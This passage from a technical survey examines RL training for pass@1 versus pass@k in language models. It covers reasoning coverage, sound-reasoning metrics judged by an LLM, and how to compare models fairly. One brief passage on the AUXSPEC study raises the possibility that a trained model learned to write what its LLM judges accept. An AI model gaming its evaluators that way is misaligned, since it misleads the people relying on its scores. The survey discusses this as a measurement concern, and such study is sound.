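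Walder and Karkhanis trained two models for pass@1 and for pass@8, with three runs of each. For mathematics they used MATH, and for coding they trained on MBPP and tested on HumanEval.

| Model and task | pass@1, trained for pass@1 | pass@1, trained for pass@8 | pass@8, trained for pass@1 | pass@8, trained for pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B, mathematics | 22.2 | 20.7 | 37.1 | 42.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 51.2 | 48.6 | 55.4 | 59.0 |
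| Gemma2-9B, code | 37.7 | 35.8 | 55.1 | 65.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 67.4 | 63.6 | 71.1 | 76.8 |

Models trained for pass@8 scored 1.6 to 3.8 points lower on pass@1, and 3.6 to 10.5 points higher on pass@8, than models trained for pass@1. Pass@1 may still have risen from its value before training in all of these runs, though by less than with pass@1 training. That could happen without any conflict between gradients, because pass@8 training stops improving the model on a problem once the model solves it fairly often. The runs by Barakat and colleagues are stronger evidence of harm, because pass@1 ended below its starting value.

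The size of this trade-off is uncertain for two reasons. First, the pass@1 runs subtracted the average reward of the other traces, while the pass@8 runs used a different baseline that leaves more noise in the updates, and that noise may have lowered their accuracy. Second, some of the Llama figures are inconsistent. Each further attempt can add no more to pass@k than the one before. The Llama coding model trained for pass@1 scored 67.38 with one attempt and 67.45 with two, so its pass@16 should be at most about 68.4, but the reported value is 72.84. The Gemma results don't have this inconsistency.

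### When pass@k training raises both scores

The trade-off disappeared on a harder task. Walder and Karkhanis trained the same two models on the easier public puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, in which the solver must find the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another, and held out a fifth of the puzzles for testing. Training for pass@8 instead of pass@1 raised Gemma2-9B's pass@1 from 2.0% to 26.7% and its pass@16 from 8.2% to 44.5%. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's pass@1 from 3.3% to 29.7%.

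They think that training for pass@k made the models explore more. Gemma solved just 12% of the training puzzles at least once during pass@1 training, compared with 84% during pass@8 training. The weights don't fully explain such a large difference. If p is small on every puzzle, all the weights are close to k, and the two gradients point in nearly the same direction. A difference could arise once the model starts to solve a few puzzles, because pass@1 training continues to focus on those while pass@8 training shifts toward others. The different baselines may also have mattered.

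Another way to limit the drop in pass@1 is to lower k during training. In one experiment, Walder and Karkhanis trained with k = 8 for 1,500 steps and with k = 1 after that. The final model had about the same pass@1 as a model trained for pass@1 throughout, and a higher pass@k at every k above 1. The paper's abstract claims a gain in both scores, but the experiment supports only the gain in pass@k.

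Chen and colleagues, a team at Renmin University and ByteDance, tested the same order of training on more models and found larger benefits. Their method also rewards sets of k traces, but it standardises the rewards as GRPO does. If a share R of the sets succeed, a correct trace gets the advantage

(1 − R) / √(R(1 − R))

and wrong traces get negative advantages that balance the total. The table gives pass@1 and pass@k as percentages, averaged over the tasks in each row. The paper describes drawing eight responses to each of these problems, but some of its mathematics scores are possible only with a larger k.

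| Model and tasks | Before training | Trained for pass@1 | Trained for pass@k | Pass@k, then pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | 1.1 / 10.8 | 5.1 / 10.9 | 5.0 / 15.4 | 5.5 / 14.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 1.0 / 9.3 | 2.0 / 12.5 | 3.0 / 17.0 | 3.3 / 13.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, mathematics | 12.6 / 35.1 | 21.2 / 48.7 | 20.9 / 52.9 | 24.2 / 52.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, mathematics | 24.6 / 54.9 | 28.8 / 57.6 | 29.0 / 60.9 | 31.4 / 58.6 |
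| Qwen2.5-7B, puzzles | 4.7 / 10.1 | 12.9 / 21.3 | 17.9 / 29.8 | 30.8 / 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, puzzles | 10.9 / 21.6 | 45.2 / 56.0 | 44.5 / 57.4 | 46.8 / 57.9 |
| Seed1.5-VL-Small, images | 62.9 / 76.4 | 63.7 / 78.9 | 63.0 / 80.0 | 64.4 / 80.7 |

Training for pass@k never lowered average pass@1 below its starting value, and left it at most 0.7 points below what training for pass@1 achieved. A second stage of pass@1 training then gave the highest pass@1 in every row. In the four mathematics rows, this second stage also lowered pass@k, as standard training usually does, but pass@k stayed above the level reached by pass@1 training alone.

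Some of the extra pass@1 may come from longer training, since these models went through two stages. Much of the largest gain, for Qwen2.5-7B on puzzles, came from cryptography puzzles, where pass@1 was 1.2% after pass@1 training, 14.0% after pass@k training and 96.9% after both. The 32B model reached 95.8% on these with pass@1 training alone, so the pass@k stage seems to have helped the smaller model learn a method that the larger one learned without it.

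The standardisation may help explain why Chen and colleagues saw so little loss of pass@1. When k = 8 and groups are very large, it reduces the ratio of the weight at p = 0.05 to the weight at p = 0.60 from about 430 to 23, so easier problems keep more influence over the update. Most of the starting models were also weak, so many updates probably taught skills that helped on both easy and hard problems. Nobody measured agreement scores in these runs, so neither explanation has been tested.

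Chen and colleagues also combined the two advantages in the same run. One version weights the pass@k advantage by the share of correct traces in the group and gives the pass@1 advantage the remaining weight. Hard problems then get strong updates, and problems the model mostly solves get weak ones. On the puzzles, this raised both pass@1 and pass@k above the scores from pass@k training alone. Another version ranked problems by the entropy of the model's responses, then applied the pass@1 advantage to the half with the highest entropy and the pass@k advantage to the rest. It scored higher on both measures than training with either advantage alone. A more extreme version, which emphasized problems with one success in 32 attempts the most, improved pass@k early on but slowed pass@1's growth.

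### Problems the model never solves

All of these methods still need the model to sometimes produce a correct trace. In *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, Yu (2025) therefore argues that pass@k is useful for diagnosing a model but may be a poor training objective. When p is close to zero, the weight is close to k, but if no sampled trace is correct, the gradient estimate is zero and the weight has no effect. When p is close to 1, the weight approaches zero, so training does little to make the model more reliable. Yu would rather keep pass@k for evaluation and encourage exploration by other means.

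The first point is correct, but it also applies to pass@1 training, so it is no reason to prefer pass@1 as the objective. The second is a real drawback, and a final stage of pass@1 training is one way to deal with it. For a single problem, the gradient of expected pass@k always has the same direction as the pass@1 gradient, as Yu argues, but Barakat and colleagues show that the directions can differ when the gradients are averaged over problems. Yu's conclusion that the pass@k gradient adds nothing new therefore does not hold in general.

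Qu and colleagues tested pass@k training on the kind of problem Yu describes, using the hard set from their experiments with easy and hard mixtures. Training for pass@k made fewer of these problems solvable within eight attempts than training for pass@1 did, and the results got worse as k increased. Average reward also fell, so there was no trade-off between the two scores on this set.

They give two reasons. First, if success on one hard problem does not carry over to others, pass@k can rise on a problem only if pass@1 rises there too, and that requires a correct trace to learn from. Second, when a correct trace does appear, rewarding the wrong traces beside it narrows the gap in reward between them, which slows learning.

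Whether the gap narrows depends on how the method scales its rewards. In Walder and Karkhanis's version, the gap for a single success among 16 traces is larger at k = 8 than at k = 1. In the standardised version by Chen and colleagues, a single success among N traces gets an advantage of √((N − k)/k). With N = 32, that is 5.57 at k = 1 and 1.73 at k = 8, so the update is much weaker at k = 8. Consistent with this, they found that larger values of k slowed training on mazes and that a higher learning rate made up for it. Step size may therefore explain some of the slowdown that Qu and colleagues saw, but a higher learning rate would not help on problems with no correct traces.

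The large gains on ARC-AGI-1 don't necessarily contradict this result, because the starting points were different. Training for pass@1 had stalled at a few per cent on those grid puzzles, which left a lot of room for a different objective to help. On the hard mathematics problems, training for pass@1 had already raised pass@16 more than fourfold.

### Reducing the noise

Noisy gradient estimates may also explain poor results. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the noise in Walder and Karkhanis's method to its baseline. In their experiments, Walder and Karkhanis credited each trace with the best reward in a set containing it minus the best reward in that set without it. Wrong traces get zero and correct ones get a positive amount, so the credit is never negative.

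Takashiro and colleagues instead compare the average result of sets of k traces that include a given trace with the average result of sets that leave it out. In a group of 16 traces with four correct and k = 8, the original method gives each correct trace +0.123 and each wrong one 0. The new method gives them +0.077 and −0.026, which add up to zero over the group. Both methods have the same average gradient, but the centred one varies less from sample to sample. Takashiro and colleagues also show that the advantages used by Chen and colleagues, though derived quite differently, are the same as theirs apart from scale.

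They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B with k = 2 and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. Compared with the original method, average pass@256 was 2.4% higher in relative terms for the Llama model and 5.2% higher for the Qwen model. Estimated gradient variance for the Llama model was 77% lower by the end of training. GRPO remained competitive at very small k, but the new method outperformed it as k grew.

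Reducing noise makes pass@k training more efficient, but it can't remove the conflict Barakat and colleagues describe, because the average gradient stays the same. Removing the conflict requires changing the objective or the update. They suggest capping the weights, giving less weight to hard problems with negative agreement scores, or adding a guard for pass@1. Such a guard could remove any part of the pass@k update that points against the pass@1 gradient, so that a small step would no longer lower pass@1. They have not yet tested any of these changes in full training runs.

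## What pass@k says about reasoning ability

A model that gets the right answer to a problem in 3 of 256 attempts is unreliable on that problem, but it can solve it within 256 attempts. All three answers might be lucky guesses, so they don't show that the model can reason its way to the answer. Pass@1 and pass@k don't distinguish reasoning from guessing if the checker looks only at the final answer, as it does in most of the mathematics experiments. A drop in pass@k could therefore mean that a model no longer finds some solutions by reasoning, or just that it makes fewer lucky guesses.

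### How guessing inflates pass@k

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed uniformly at random would have a pass@1 of 0.1%. With 1,024 guesses per problem, its chance of being right at least once would be 1 − 0.999^1,024, or about 64%, and it would get credit for about 19 of the 30 problems. Real models can often rule out most of the candidates. If 100 equally plausible answers remain, 256 random guesses will include the right one 92% of the time.

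Guessing therefore hardly affects pass@1 but can account for most of pass@k at large k. It also helps the model with more varied answers more, and that is usually the base model. A trained model that repeats one wrong answer in most of its attempts makes few distinct guesses, so it is less likely to reach the right answer by chance.

Yue and colleagues tested for this on the GSM8K problems that each model solved at least once but in fewer than 5% of attempts. They read every trace that reached the right answer. The base model had at least one sound trace for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25.

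On AIME 2024, they removed 12 of the 30 problems because the base model occasionally got them right without writing out any reasoning. The base model still overtook the trained one on the remaining 18. Among the hardest of these, the base model had a sound trace for five of six problems and the trained model for four of six. These counts leave out one problem where the base model skipped too many steps for a clear verdict. On hard problems with images, both models had a sound trace for seven of eight.

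These checks suggest that lucky guesses were not the main reason for the base model's wider coverage, but they involve few problems. Soundness is also hard to judge, because readers might disagree about whether to accept a trace that uses the right method but contains arithmetic errors. In one trace that Yue and colleagues print as an example of correct reasoning, the base model calculates how many of a town's 900 residents own all four items on a list. It sets up the right equation after two failed attempts, but then adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, so the model still reaches the correct answer of 73.

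### Requiring sound reasoning as well as a correct answer

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply the stricter standard. Their metric, CoT-Pass@K, counts a trace as a success only if both its answer and its chain of thought (the written reasoning) are correct. They otherwise calculate it like pass@k.

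One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with its DAPO-trained version, DAPO-Qwen-32B. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained one, as usual. When correct answers also had to be backed by sound reasoning, the trained model stayed well ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended, so the base model could not have memorised the answers.

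The stricter metric removes correct answers reached through faulty reasoning. In one of their examples, a problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola, the base model wrongly assumes that the rhombus is a square and puts the intersection of its diagonals in the wrong place, yet it reaches the correct answer, 480.

The result does not extend to the other benchmarks. On MATH-500 and AMC23, the base model largely caught up even under the stricter metric, and on Minerva, training did not improve performance. Wen and colleagues suggest that Minerva's many physics questions and free-form answers differ too much from DAPO's training data, which consists of mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Their evidence for wider coverage in mathematics therefore comes from two sets of 30 problems.

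It also depends on the judge, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that assesses each trace three times. Wen and colleagues report results under three rules, which accept a trace if any, most or all of the verdicts are favourable. If the judge wrongly accepts a flawed trace 10% of the time and its errors are independent, that trace passes 27% of the time under the "any" rule, 2.8% under "most" and 0.1% under "all".

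Even small error rates matter at large k. Suppose a model reaches the right answer through bad reasoning in 100 of 1,024 attempts. The majority rule would then accept at least one of those traces 94% of the time, and the unanimous rule about 10%. In practice the rules probably help less than this, because one model reading the same text three times is likely to repeat its mistakes.

The judge may also reject correct but terse traces, because its instructions treat missing steps as a fault. Such errors could make the base model look worse than it is. Wen and colleagues inspected problems where a model occasionally reached the right answer but the judge rejected every such trace, and they agreed with the judge on the critical errors. This check is useful for finding wrongful rejections, but it would not catch flawed traces that the judge wrongly accepted from the trained model.

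They also explain how a reward for the answer alone can improve reasoning. Suppose that sound reasoning leads to the right answer with probability α and flawed reasoning with a lower probability β. If a share c of the traces is sound and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, the average GRPO advantages in a large group are

sound traces: (1 − c)(α − β)/σ

flawed traces: −c(α − β)/σ

With c = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, sound traces have an average advantage of +1.46 and flawed ones −0.36. Training therefore tends to favour sound reasoning, even though a flawed trace that happens to reach the right answer still gets +1.69. This argument applies to one problem at a time and groups all sound traces together, so it does not rule out one sound method displacing another, or updates for one problem lowering success on others.

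After 400 steps of their own DAPO run, the model answered most of the training questions correctly almost every time, but on the median question the judge rated only about 70% of those correct traces as sound. When every answer in a group is correct, the group produces no update, so the process stops there and a reward based only on answers cannot correct the remaining flaws.

### Checkers that leave less to luck

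Lucky guesses can't explain every loss of coverage. A guess is unlikely to pass a formal proof checker or thorough code tests, yet He and colleagues found losses on Lean proofs, and Yue and colleagues found them on code.

Other code results show the opposite. Wen and colleagues compared AceReason-Nemotron-7B with the distilled model it was trained from on six versions of LiveCodeBench. The trained model clearly led on most versions, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Skywork-OR1-7B also kept its lead over the same starting model on the latest version, entirely because of medium and hard problems. But in mathematics, a related Skywork model showed no clear advantage at large k, even when only answers with sound reasoning counted. RL can apparently widen a model's coverage in one subject without doing so in another.

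### Finishing, reliability and reach

Yue and colleagues argue that the reasoning of trained models already exists in their base models. Part of their evidence is perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is under a model, based on the average log-probability per token. On two AIME problems, the trained model's traces had about the same perplexity under the base model as the base model's own more typical traces.

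Because perplexity is an average, it can hide a rare but decisive step. Suppose a trace of 1,000 tokens contains one crucial token that the base model would choose once in 10,000 times. Making that token certain would lower the trace's perplexity by less than 1% but make the trace 10,000 times more likely. Low perplexity is therefore weak evidence that the base model would produce the trace within a realistic number of attempts.

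A more direct approach is to look at where the improvement in pass@1 comes from. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with the models from which their RL training started. All of the starting models already wrote long reasoning before answering. Yang divides each change in pass@1 into three parts:

- Finishing is the change due to completing more or fewer answers within the token limit.
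- Reliability is the change due to being right more or less often once an answer is complete.
- Reach is the trained model's success on problems where the starting model completed all eight attempts and got every one wrong, minus the starting model's success on problems where the trained model did the same.

Suppose a starting model finishes 60% of its attempts and gets 70% of the finished ones right, while the trained model finishes 90% and gets 72% of those right. Leaving reach aside, pass@1 rises from 42.0% to 64.8%. Finishing more attempts accounts for 21.6 points of the gain (0.30 × 0.72), and greater reliability on finished attempts accounts for 1.2 points (0.60 × 0.02). If the two weren't separated, the gain would look like a large improvement in reasoning.

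The real models show a similar effect under tight token limits. At 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, whether the models finished their answers accounted for 82% of the change in score, counting losses as well as gains. Yang then selected problems where training had helped under the 4,000-token limit and gave the starting models 64,000 tokens. Their score on these problems rose from 44% to 80%, above the 68% that the trained models scored with 4,000.

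Sixteen of the 20 models had trained with limits that their starting models rarely hit. On physics problems, these 16 gained an average of 3.2 percentage points from reliability and only 0.2 from finishing. Reach averaged 0.3 points across all 20 models and did not exceed 2.1 points for any model on any of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems.

Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. Of these, 121 came from comparisons at 16,000 tokens. The starting models solved 87 of them with 56 more attempts. Another 22 were no longer solved by the trained model alone when Yang generated new traces. Nine differed only in the form of the answer, and three were real wins. The other 23 problems came from comparisons at the models' training limits and included two more real wins, for a total of five out of 144.

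This is good evidence that most of the improvement in these models comes from finishing more often and making fewer mistakes. It is weaker evidence about coverage at large k, because reach depends on only eight attempts per model. Reach is also a net figure, so gains on some problems can cancel losses on others. At 16,000 tokens, there were 128 cases in which a trained model solved a problem and the starting model completed all eight attempts but got every one wrong, and 153 cases of the reverse.

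The definition of reach is also strict. If the starting model never solves a problem but leaves even one attempt unfinished, any gain on that problem counts as finishing or reliability, not reach. Such problems account for about a tenth of the gain for models trained with ample token limits, and about a third for those trained with tight ones. Of these problems, the starting models given 64,000 tokens solved fewer than half of those the trained models got right, so some of this gain may be new ability.

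### Longer training

ProRL is a series of models trained for much longer than usual. According to Wen and colleagues, its developers found new patterns of reasoning after training but also acknowledged a loss in pass@k. In the crossover tests described earlier, ProRL-1.5B also lost about two points of coverage at 128 attempts.

Yang's comparison includes a later version, ProRL v2, which trained for 3,000 steps with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. At that limit, its entire gain on physics came from finishing more attempts. But it also produced two of the five confirmed new solutions, and its reach would be 6.7 points if problems with unfinished attempts counted as unsolved. Among the 16 models with published step counts, training length had little relation to reach (rank correlation 0.13). These models also differ in data and method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of longer training.

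### A case where RL clearly widened coverage

The clearest expansion comes from a task unfamiliar to most language models. In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained models to turn descriptions of programming problems into formal Lean specifications, which state exactly which inputs are valid and which outputs are correct. They fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on about 19,500 examples, then trained it with RL.

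On 300 test problems, RL raised pass@1 from 18.7% to 65.7%, and the RL-trained model had a higher pass@k than the fine-tuned model at every k. At k = 256, the RL-trained model solved 96.3% of the problems and the fine-tuned model 85.7%. The RL-trained model solved more problems in eight attempts (88.2%) than the fine-tuned model did in 256. Within 256 attempts, the RL-trained model solved 33 problems that the fine-tuned model did not, and missed one that the fine-tuned model solved.

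The graded reward partly explains how training could make progress on problems the model never fully solved. A specification that failed to compile earned 0.1, one that failed its tests earned 0.2, one that failed only the final quality check earned 0.4, and one that passed everything earned 1. In 37% of the groups for this task, no trace passed every check. A 0/1 reward would have given no training signal in those groups, but the graded reward still gave traces different scores in 88% of them. Repair tasks, in which the model revised its own failed attempts using compiler messages or a judge's comments, also made up 40% of each training batch.

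The comparison starts from the fine-tuned model, so it doesn't show that RL widened the coverage of the original Qwen3.8-27B. Fine-tuning had also damaged other abilities. Accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 84.1% to 31.0%, then recovered to 69.3% during RL. Some of the gain on specifications may therefore come from restoring general reasoning that fine-tuning had suppressed.

Language models also helped to judge the specifications in both training and testing, so the trained model may have learned to write what those judges tend to accept. Two of the authors reviewed 100 accepted specifications and confirmed 90. On Verina, a separate benchmark that compares specifications with expert-written ones on test cases, pass@4 rose from 77.2% after fine-tuning to 90.5% after RL. Learning to write what the judges accept would not explain that increase.

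### Adding solutions from a stronger model

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) widened coverage in mathematics by giving the model a few solutions it was unlikely to find by itself. They sampled up to 256 attempts at each training problem to find the ones the model rarely or never solved. A teacher model wrote solutions to 20 to 43 of these problems, and the model learned to reproduce them before GRPO training. They repeated the process three times.

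Across five models and three benchmarks, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models. Ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5 points. The largest gains are hard to interpret because some of the starting scores are oddly low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which Wen and colleagues used as a judge, solved only 15.2% of MATH500 problems on its first attempt and none of the AIME 2024 problems. The paper doesn't state a limit on response length, but a tight limit could produce such scores by cutting off responses. Part of the gains would then come from models finishing more of their responses within the limit.

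Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had more normal starting scores. Its pass@256 rose from 46.7% to 60.0% on AIME 2024, a gain of four problems, and from 53.3% to 63.3% on AIME 2025, a gain of three. Cai and colleagues also report that their method solved 226 of the 538 problems the starting models had failed, but these counts do not match the scores. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the pass@256 scores imply 53 unsolved problems, but the reported count is 86.

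Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a distilled version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and the distilled model scored clearly higher at every k they tested. Oat-Zero, the version trained by RL, did not show this advantage at large k. They conclude that distillation can introduce new reasoning patterns. That is plausible, but the distilled model learned from a much stronger model's solutions while Oat-Zero learned from its own attempts, so the comparison doesn't test the two algorithms with the same information.

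### Why coverage grows in some settings and shrinks in others

Coverage grew most clearly when training gave the model information beyond a right-or-wrong score for its own attempts. The source of that information seems to matter more than whether the model learns by imitation or by RL. When Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on traces from its own RL-trained version, it had nearly the same pass@k curve as the RL-trained version. Imitation extended coverage in the distillation experiment probably because DeepSeek-R1 could solve problems the student could not.

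The kind of skill probably matters too. Almost every problem in *AUXSPEC* requires the same unfamiliar ability, writing valid specifications in Lean, so an update for one problem is likely to help with others. In competition mathematics, the base model often already has most of the necessary methods, as its high pass@256 on MATH500 suggests, so training can add little coverage and can reduce it considerably through interference.

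Repeated training on the same problems may add to the loss of coverage. Yue and colleagues' long training run made about 29 passes through 2,000 problems (450 steps of 128 problems each), whereas Wang and colleagues made a single pass through their 13,637 tasks. Repetition cannot be the whole explanation, because the Lean prover trained by He and colleagues lost coverage after training on each theorem only once.

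The studies differ in all these respects at once, so comparing them cannot show which one matters most. Nearly all of them also use open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. The largest AI systems of 2026 have different starting models, data and training methods, so these results do not establish a limit on what RL can add to those systems.

### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison should show the whole pass@k curve, because comparing only the two endpoints can miss a crossing, or a second crossing at a larger k. It should also report how often each model finishes its responses, because a length limit can disadvantage either model. In Yang's study, three models scored below their starting models on physics with a 16,000-token limit, but not with the longer limits used in their training.

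Temperature also has to be chosen carefully. Yue and colleagues found that the base model became incoherent above a temperature of 1.0 while the trained model remained fairly stable, so using the same high temperature for both would favour the trained model. They used 0.6 because both models performed well at that setting. A more thorough test would use a separate set of problems to choose the best temperature for each model at each k, and then compare the models.

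Strict answer matching can also distort the results. When Yang used a more lenient judge to recheck physics answers that the automatic checker had rejected, the judge accepted 3% to 6% of those from the smallest models and 10% to 17% of those from models with 4 billion parameters or more. A model can therefore appear to reason better when it has only learned the expected answer format.

Averages should come with counts of the problems that each model solves and the other does not. These counts need fresh samples, because when problems are chosen for a model's failures, the model may have failed some of them by bad luck. Most of the apparent new solutions in Yang's study disappeared when the starting model got more attempts.

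The same counts help show how much evidence a benchmark provides. Yue and colleagues compared the 7B pair on AIME 2024, and all four differences favoured the base model. If each difference were equally likely to favour either model, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance one time in eight. For the 33-to-1 split in *AUXSPEC*, the chance is about four in a billion. Neither figure accounts for variation between training runs, which only repeated runs can measure.

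### Being right on every try

Pass@k measures whether a model succeeds at least once in k attempts. Someone who cannot check the answers may care more about whether the model is right every time. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all k are correct is the average of p(x)^k over the problems, where p(x) is the chance that a single attempt at problem x is correct.

The two measures can rank the same models in opposite orders. In the two-problem example at the start, sharpening lowered pass@8 but raised the average chance of getting all eight attempts right from 0.8% to 33%.

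Two models with the same high pass@1 can differ in how reliably they solve each problem. A model that solves each problem 90% of the time has the same pass@1 as one that always solves nine problems out of ten and never solves the tenth. In eight attempts at a problem, the first model almost always finds at least one correct answer, but all eight are correct only 43% of the time. The second model scores 90% on both measures. A mathematician with a proof checker would prefer the first model, while a user who must act on a single unchecked answer would prefer the second if they could tell which problems it fails.
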